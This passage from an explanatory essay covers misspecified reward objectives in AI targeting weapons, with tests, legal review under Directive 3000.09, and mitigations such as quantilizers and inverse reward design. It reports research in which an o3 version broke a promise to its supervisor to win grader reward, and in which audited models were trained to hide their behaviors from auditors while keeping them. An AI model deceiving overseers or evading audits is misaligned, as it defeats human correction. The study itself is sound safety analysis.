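To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The test identified the right party in nearly every comparison, except that the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

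They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. By the formula above, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. But the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main sets of coding tasks.

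This test measures something slightly different from a wrong reward. A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves well if the grader is right, and a simple policy can learn a bad reward without any notion of a grader. A targeting policy that processes only sensor data also has no beliefs that documents could change.

But the contrastive design transfers well. Engineers can replay one situation in a simulator, change a single fact and see whether the choice changes. In the five-option example, they could vary the harm of B and leave everything else alone. If the reward is again R − wH, with a weight w on civilian harm, the policy switches from B to C when B's harm rises above

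2 + 1/w.

With the intended weight of 1, the policy switches away from B at a harm of 3. With a weight of 0.2 it switches at 7, and with a weight of zero it never switches. The replay therefore exposes the policy with a weight of 0.2, which looked correct in the original example, because it still chooses B when B's harm is 4, 5 or 6.

Replaying a simulated scenario with one fact changed is probably the most useful test for a targeting policy, since it needs neither a veto nor a real attack. Its main weakness is that someone has to think of the fact to change. Engineers who vary the number of people nearby but never the water supply will miss a reward that omits water. The simulator also has to resemble the real world closely enough for the policy to behave the same way in both. If the policy receives no information about a certain harm, no replay can make it respond to that harm, and engineers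 can establish this by reading its list of inputs.

### Watching a trait spread during training

Investigators who have access to the training run can look for harmful tendencies as they develop. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form, for a policy choosing among actions, the equation is

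change in average z = Cov(g, z).

Here z measures how strongly each action shows the trait, and g is the factor by which a training step multiplies that action's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when z and g tend to be high together.

Suppose a policy starts by choosing at random among the four permitted options in the example, so the average harm is 2.75. One training step then multiplies each option's probability by its reward divided by the average reward of 5. The probability of B rises from 25% to 45%, C rises to 40%, D falls to 15%, and holding fire falls to zero. The average harm rises by 2.1 to 4.85, even though the reward does not include harm. This increase equals the covariance between harm and the multiplier. If the step used the intended value R − H instead, the average harm would fall to about 1.3.

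The paper's toy model behaved as the equation predicts. Its reward depended on an action's quality and ignored a second trait. Training made that trait more common when it was positively correlated with the reward and less common when the correlation was negative. If no action showed the trait, training could not change how common it was.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause. An earlier toy model, described in *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is very rare at first.

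Engineers could record the average avoidable harm a targeting policy causes at regular points in training. This requires only the policy's actions and estimates of their effects, so it is easier to apply to a targeting policy than a test that relies on questioning a language model. A rise in avoidable harm would be stronger evidence of a wrong objective than a rise in total harm, which could simply mean that a policy that mostly held fire is learning to attack. The engineers would still have to choose which trait to measure, and the test would not detect changes in others.

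### Legal reviews and Directive 3000.09

Officials can demand these tests during a weapons review, before anyone uses the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". It doesn't mention training objectives or prescribe any method of review.

Reviewers may examine the reward because it affects what the weapon will do, but they are deciding whether the weapon's use would be unlawful. If the policy tends to choose one lawful target over another, that tendency is a reason to fail the review only if the choices break a rule, such as the duty to choose, among targets offering a similar military advantage, the one whose attack would endanger civilians least.

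The United States is not a party to the Protocol but requires legal reviews under its own rules. Its separate policy for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last published as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The list of requirements for each approval does not mention a reward or a training objective.

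Some of the directive's wording comes close to covering the reward. Before development, officials must verify that the design, including its "target selection and engagement logic", accounts for risks to non-targets in line with the commander's intent. In a learned policy, the reward largely determines that logic, so a reviewer would have good grounds to ask to see the reward. The directive also requires testers to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior".

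The directive's definition of an unintended engagement goes further than Article 36 because it includes unacceptable collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement "and commander's intent". On a natural reading, a lawful attack could count as an unintended engagement if it did much more harm than the commander wanted. Choosing B over C could therefore be a failure under the directive even though it passes the legal filter. But the directive does not include a method for finding such failures, and ordinary test scenarios might never include the choice that exposes them.

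Retraining could also introduce a wrong objective without triggering a new senior review. The directive requires that review if a modified weapon's algorithms, missions, environments or targets differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them, but a new reward might leave all of these looking similar on paper. The directive also requires tests after later changes to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". If engineers retrained the policy on a worse reward and left the filter unchanged, the filter would pass that check.

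The senior review doesn't cover operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming equipment such as missiles and drones, and the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need. The exemption for defensive weapons makes some sense, because a weapon that can only shoot at incoming objects has few ways to depart from its intended objective.

It is hard to know what reviewers do in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. Four of the ten officials in the GAO survey said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. The division that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026,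 according to KJZZ.

Legal reviewers also face pressure to work faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September 2026, Hegseth ordered legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to take no more than ten days from receipt of the required information. Ten days would leave little time to train comparison copies or replay thousands of situations. If the required information included the results of such tests, however, the developer would have to run them before the ten days began.

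The directive may be about to change. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On June 5, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text seems to have become public by early December. If the Pentagon has issued a new version privately, the 2023 wording may no longer apply.

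### When developers train on a test

A test is less informative once developers use it to decide what to train. Suppose half of candidate policies have a wrong objective, and a test passes 10% of those and 95% of the sound ones. If developers run the test once, about 10% of the policies that pass have a wrong objective.

Now suppose they respond to each failure by retraining the policy on the same reward and testing it again, up to 20 times, with the same chance of passing each time. Even if nobody cheats, about 88% of the policies with a wrong objective eventually pass, along with virtually all the sound ones. About 47% of the policies that pass then have a wrong objective, so passing is almost no evidence that a policy is sound.

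Adding the crowding test to the reward can make the test fail sooner. If engineers penalize proposals in the last bin below the harm limit, the policy can shift its proposals to 94% of the limit, where the test no longer counts them. The harm then falls slightly and the warning disappears, but the reward still omits whatever it omitted before.

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues collected the prompts that got their models to confess to hidden behaviors, then trained the models to respond without revealing anything. The models confessed much less often afterward, even when given new prompts, but kept the behaviors. More thorough training of this kind made the models even harder to audit.

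Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to pursue its grader's approval can earn the same high reward as one that shares the developers' aims. Adding more varied training cases may therefore not help.

Test cases become less useful each time their results influence training. If engineers correct the reward after a failed replay, they need new situations to test the correction. Developers can preserve some of a test's value by having a separate team keep a set of cases secret, limiting attempts, and reporting every failure along with the final pass.

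## Changing the objective or limiting how hard it is pursued

Once a test exposes a wrong objective, engineers can correct the reward, strengthen the filter or make the policy optimize less. Commanders can also keep some decisions away from the policy. All of these help in the five-option example, but each depends on something a real weapon may lack.

### Counting civilian harm in the reward

The most direct repair is to train the policy on R − wH instead of R, where w is the weight on civilian harm. As noted earlier, when the filter blocks A, the policy chooses C for any w between 1/7 and 2.5. The intended weight is 1, so the policy would still choose C if designers set w to a fifth of that value or twice it.

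In other situations, the weight w may need to be more precise. In the earlier choice between an attack with an advantage of 10 and a harm of 8 and one with an advantage of 7 and a harm of 1, the policy picks the second only if w is more than 3/7. Engineers could search a simulator for similarly close choices and ask commanders about them to find out how accurate the weight has to be.

Even the right weight fails if the harm estimates are wrong, because the policy tends to select attacks whose estimates are too low. Suppose a well-understood attack has an advantage of 8 and a harm of 3. Ten other attacks have the same advantage but a harm of 6. The estimate for each of these ten is equally likely to be 2 or 10, so it is right on average. Yet the policy picks the well-understood attack only if all ten estimates are too high, which happens about once in a thousand times. Otherwise it picks an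 attack with an estimated harm of 2 and an actual harm of 6. With one uncertain attack instead of ten, it would make this mistake half the time. Changing w doesn't help, since any positive weight favors an estimate of 2 over an estimate of 3.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with showing in 2006 that estimates for selected options are systematically too favorable. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin proved that the curse can create large false benefits even when the models are accurate and well calibrated. They also examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions in *Management Science* and found that all but two relied on a method with this flaw.

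In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in a simulated robot arm that handled objects near obstacles and human hands. At each step, the software generated up to 75 candidate movements, predicted what each would do, and carried out the one with the best score for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to the predictions.

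In one analysis, researchers discarded every movement the software predicted to be unsafe and then chose the best of the rest, much as a policy does under a veto filter. Over the same saved decisions, the number of unsafe movements selected rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. All of these had passed the safety check, so no rule that used only the same predictions could have removed them.

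Across 60 tasks and three kinds of prediction error, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 still cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With perfect predictions, the share fell to 4.5%, so the errors eliminated about four-fifths of the safety gain.

One partial fix is to penalize uncertainty. If the designers add 4 to every uncertain estimate in the example, the underestimated attacks count as 6 and the policy picks the well-understood attack. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that such a penalty made selection among language-model answers more robust to scoring errors. But the penalty works only if the system can identify which estimates are uncertain, and the outdated database entry for the school in Minab would probably have looked reliable.

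### A filter that compares options

Engineers could instead leave the reward unchanged and use the comparative rule described earlier, which rejects an option if another within one point of its reward does less harm. This rule excludes B and permits C, as does the legal duty to choose the less harmful of two similar targets.

The outcome depends on where the options come from. If the policy submits only B, the filter has nothing to compare it with and permits it. Training could encourage the policy to leave C out, because submitting B alone earns 9 points, while submitting both B and C leads to C and earns 8.

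A separate program could generate the alternatives, with a reward for finding attacks that offer a similar advantage with less harm. But if that program underestimated the harm of some alternatives, the comparison would suffer from the optimizer's curse, and the filter might reject a good attack in favor of a worse one.

The rule's wording also matters. Suppose ten attacks have advantages that fall from 10 to 1 in steps of 1, and harms that fall from 3.0 to 2.1 in steps of 0.1. For each of the first nine, the next attack has one point less advantage and does slightly less harm, and the last attack is within one point of holding fire. The filter therefore refuses all ten, although the first has an intended value of 7.

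Measuring the one-point allowance from the highest-scoring option avoids this chain. The filter would then compare only the attacks worth 10 and 9, and choose the one worth 9. Many commanders would object to giving up a point of advantage for 0.1 less harm, so the designers would also have to set a minimum reduction in harm for each point given up, which is again a weight like w.

### Picking a good option instead of the best one

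A quantilizer is a system that limits how strongly it optimizes. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI summarized the paper in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which specifies how often a trusted source, such as a human staff, would take each action. It ranks the actions by reward, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that part at random.

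If the base distribution gives the four permitted options equal chances and q is one half, the system picks B or C with equal probability. The expected harm is 5.5 instead of 9.

A quantilizer also guarantees a limit on expected harm. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution, the quantilizer takes that action with probability at most D(a)/q, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Here the base distribution's expected harm is 2.75 and the limit is 5.5, which the system reaches exactly. The limit applies to any kind of harm in a single decision, including harm nobody thought to measure, such as the loss of a town's water.

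A better base distribution improves the result. Suppose a human staff would choose B 5% of the time, C 60%, D 25%, and hold fire 10%.

| How the system chooses | Expected reward | Expected harm | Expected intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Top half of an equal mix | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Like the human staff | 6 | 1.65 | 4.35 |
| Top half of the staff's choices | 8.1 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
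| Top tenth of the staff's choices | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3 |

The top half of the staff's choices does better than the staff. The top tenth does worse, because half of it consists of B.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The chance of getting the rotten one is small, whereas a picker that optimized as hard as possible might choose only from bad apples. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Armed forces would probably use records of past decisions. If those records came from a unit that often misclassified its strikes, as Talon Anvil allegedly did in Syria, the quantilizer could repeat that behavior up to 1/q times as often as the unit did.

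Repeated decisions are another weakness. Suppose a town loses its water only if five particular strikes all happen, and a human staff would independently order each with a probability of 10%. The chance of all five is 1 in 100,000. A quantilizer with q at one half could double each probability to 20%, making the chance of all five 32 times as high.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) found that the guarantee is useful only if there is a limit on how much the reward can understate an action's value. A reward that leaves out harm meets this condition because it only overstates value. Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. In all three, they beat systems that maximized a flawed reward, but they clearly beat plain imitation of people in only one and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

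A related method lets the policy optimize but penalizes it for departing from a trusted one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied training that maximizes

J(π) − λ√χ²,

where J(π) is the policy's expected reward. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) compares how often the new policy and the trusted one visit each situation and take each action there. It grows quickly when the new policy often does something that the trusted one rarely does. Their theorem suggests setting

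λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the trusted policy and r is the correlation between that reward and the true objective. A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

With the human staff as the trusted policy, r is about 0.76 and λ is about 1.9. The reward looks good on the staff's decisions because B is rare. With the penalty, always choosing B scores 0.6 instead of 9, and always choosing C scores 6.4 instead of 8. The best policy under the penalty chooses C about 90% of the time and B about 10%, almost the same mix as the top half of the staff's choices. In practice, nobody would know r exactly, because calculating it requires the true objective.

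Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in several simulations. In one, a policy gave insulin to patients with diabetes, and its reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Without the penalty, the median score on the true objective was about −599,000, compared with −73,000 for the trusted policy. With the penalty, it was about −48,000, close to the −43,000 of a policy trained on the true objective.

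A simpler penalty, which compares only the actions chosen in each situation, did not improve on the trusted policy in this task. Giving slightly less insulin each time looks like a small change, but it can eventually push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on a targeting policy would likewise need to cover the situations the policy creates, since a small shift toward electrical substations can use up a town's spare capacity.

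Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) argue in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that this penalty gives only a weak worst-case guarantee. Policies they trained against the most damaging reward consistent with the known correlation had better worst-case results. But neither approach guarantees anything about actions the trusted policy never takes. A human staff's records contain no examples of actions only a machine could take, such as coordinating hundreds of attacks within seconds. The weapon would have to avoid these actions to keep the guarantee, even though they may be the reason for buying it.

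Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that uniformly limiting optimization would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. The loss is small in the five-option example, where the reward falls from 9 to 8.1, but a commander might object to the random choice because, after an attack with many casualties, the only explanation for choosing B instead of C might be a random number.

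It is also hard to know how much to limit selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which stronger selection no longer improves the true result. In the robot simulations by Khattar and colleagues, choosing among 75 candidates at random, with a moderate preference for high scores, worked better than always taking the top-scoring one. For one kind of prediction error, it cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2% of runs. However, the best strength of preference differed between kinds of error, and a very weak preference lost most of the benefit of having so many candidates.

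### Treating the reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with certain situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should treat the reward as evidence of what its designers wanted in those situations, without assuming that the reward is right elsewhere.

In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward does not cover. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it.

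The alternative is to consider many possible true rewards. The method assumes that designers probably chose a reward that worked well in their tests:

P(R̃ | R*) ∝ exp(β V),

where R̃ is the reward they wrote, R* is a candidate for what they really want, and V is how well the behavior that R̃ produces in the tests scores under R*. A larger β means more trust in the designers. Bayes' rule then converts this into a probability for each candidate. The test maps had no lava, so a reward that penalizes lava heavily fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it. The robot plans for the worst of the plausible candidates and drives around the lava.

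Suppose a targeting policy's designers tested its reward R only on a desert range with no civilians. Any weight on civilian harm H would have produced the same behavior there, so the designers can't infer the weight from the tests. If the policy considers weights from 0 to 2 and plans for the worst case, it scores each option as R − 2H. B then gets −9, C gets 4 and D gets 3, so the policy chooses C without the designers having to write a penalty for harm.

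If the policy considers weights up to 3, however, C gets 2 and D still gets 3. The policy chooses D, which has only half of C's intended value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. They expected the method to be most useful for identifying questions to ask the designer. The designer could answer such questions during testing, but perhaps not during an attack if the weapon has no radio link.

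The method also fails if none of the candidates is close to the true reward. If the policy has no information about water supplies, no candidate can penalize damage to them. In the experiments, the robot reliably avoided lava when it had a direct indicator for each type of terrain. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted everything into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target. A targeting policy that relies on recognition software would face a similar problem. These experiments all used small grid worlds with simple rewards, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work in a war.

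### Letting people choose

A commander could skip the final optimization and choose from a list. An officer who sees B and C with their expected harms would probably pick C, even if nobody had specified a weight for harm. But someone still has to produce the list, and if it contains only B, the officer is in the same position as the comparative filter.

The main military objection is speed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If 20 officers had shared the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran and worked around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. That is enough to compare three options, but often not enough to recheck the intelligence behind them. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds,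 and jamming can cut the link to an operator.

People also don't reliably correct a machine's mistakes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 participants decided whether briefly shown images contained enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54%. Participants had recorded their own answer first, but this was not enough to prevent overtrust. The images were deliberately hard to remember, and the researchers did not intend the task to model real military procedures.

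Military training may make people more selective about the advice they accept. Kahn and colleagues gave an aircraft identification task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. After receiving advice attributed to an algorithm or a human analyst, the cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the comparison group. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, while the comparison group made almost no distinction.

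This evidence is encouraging but limited. The cadets were already better at the task, with 77% accuracy in practice rounds compared with 52% for the public, so they had less reason to take advice. They were also students answering a 12-minute survey. Both experiments tested whether people could identify an enemy, while a reviewer of B would have to notice that a lawful attack on a real enemy was a poor choice.

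Rejecting a machine's advice can also be a mistake. Kahn and colleagues point to the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that result under extreme stress.

The Minab strike shows how review can fail without any disagreement. Former military officials said in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) that reviewers would normally have checked the target one or two days beforehand. Unless they compared new images with old ones, they would have had little reason to doubt the file. The military also has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Some targeting experts want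 software to compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person. This would use reviewers' time better than asking them to approve every target.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept, found no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm, although supporters of military AI argue that it improves accuracy. A rise in deaths after the military adopted a system doesn't prove that the system caused it, but the burden of proof should be on those who want to reduce human review.

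### Narrow limits and prohibitions

Commanders can also restrict where, when and against what the policy operates. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends limits on duration, area and scale, and suggests restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The target restriction would exclude many of the targets that are hardest for a legal filter to classify, such as a power station that also supplies homes.

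A limit on target type would not prevent the destruction of the bridge in the bridge example, because the policy aims at military vehicles and destroys the bridge in the process. Another suggested limit would confine the weapon to situations without civilians or civilian objects, which would rule out that attack. The lack of a harm term in the reward would also matter much less, because there would be little civilian harm to leave out.

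In the five-option example, such a limit would leave only D and holding fire. It would prevent the harm from B but also rule out C. The military objection is that enemies often fight from towns, and a weapon that can't operate there may give them another reason to stay. Short missions also prevent some useful tasks, such as watching a road for several days. A commander could instead send people to do what the weapon is not allowed to do, although this puts soldiers at risk and does not guarantee less civilian harm.

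The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) also wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapons, those that target people directly and those whose functioning and effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The second ban might cover many learned policies, but a policy that always chooses B is easy to predict, so the ban would not cover every policy with a misspecified objective. The first ban would not stop attacks on bridges or power stations.

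Opponents reply that a ban could rule out a future weapon that spares more civilians than soldiers do. Armed forces also worry that an enemy would ignore the ban and gain a speed advantage. The Red Cross points to earlier bans on certain exploding bullets and blinding lasers as evidence that states can prohibit a weapon before it causes widespread suffering. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for treaty negotiations, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

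Checking compliance would be harder than with those earlier weapons. An inspector can recognize a blinding laser by examining it, but whether a drone complies with a ban could depend on which software its owner installs.
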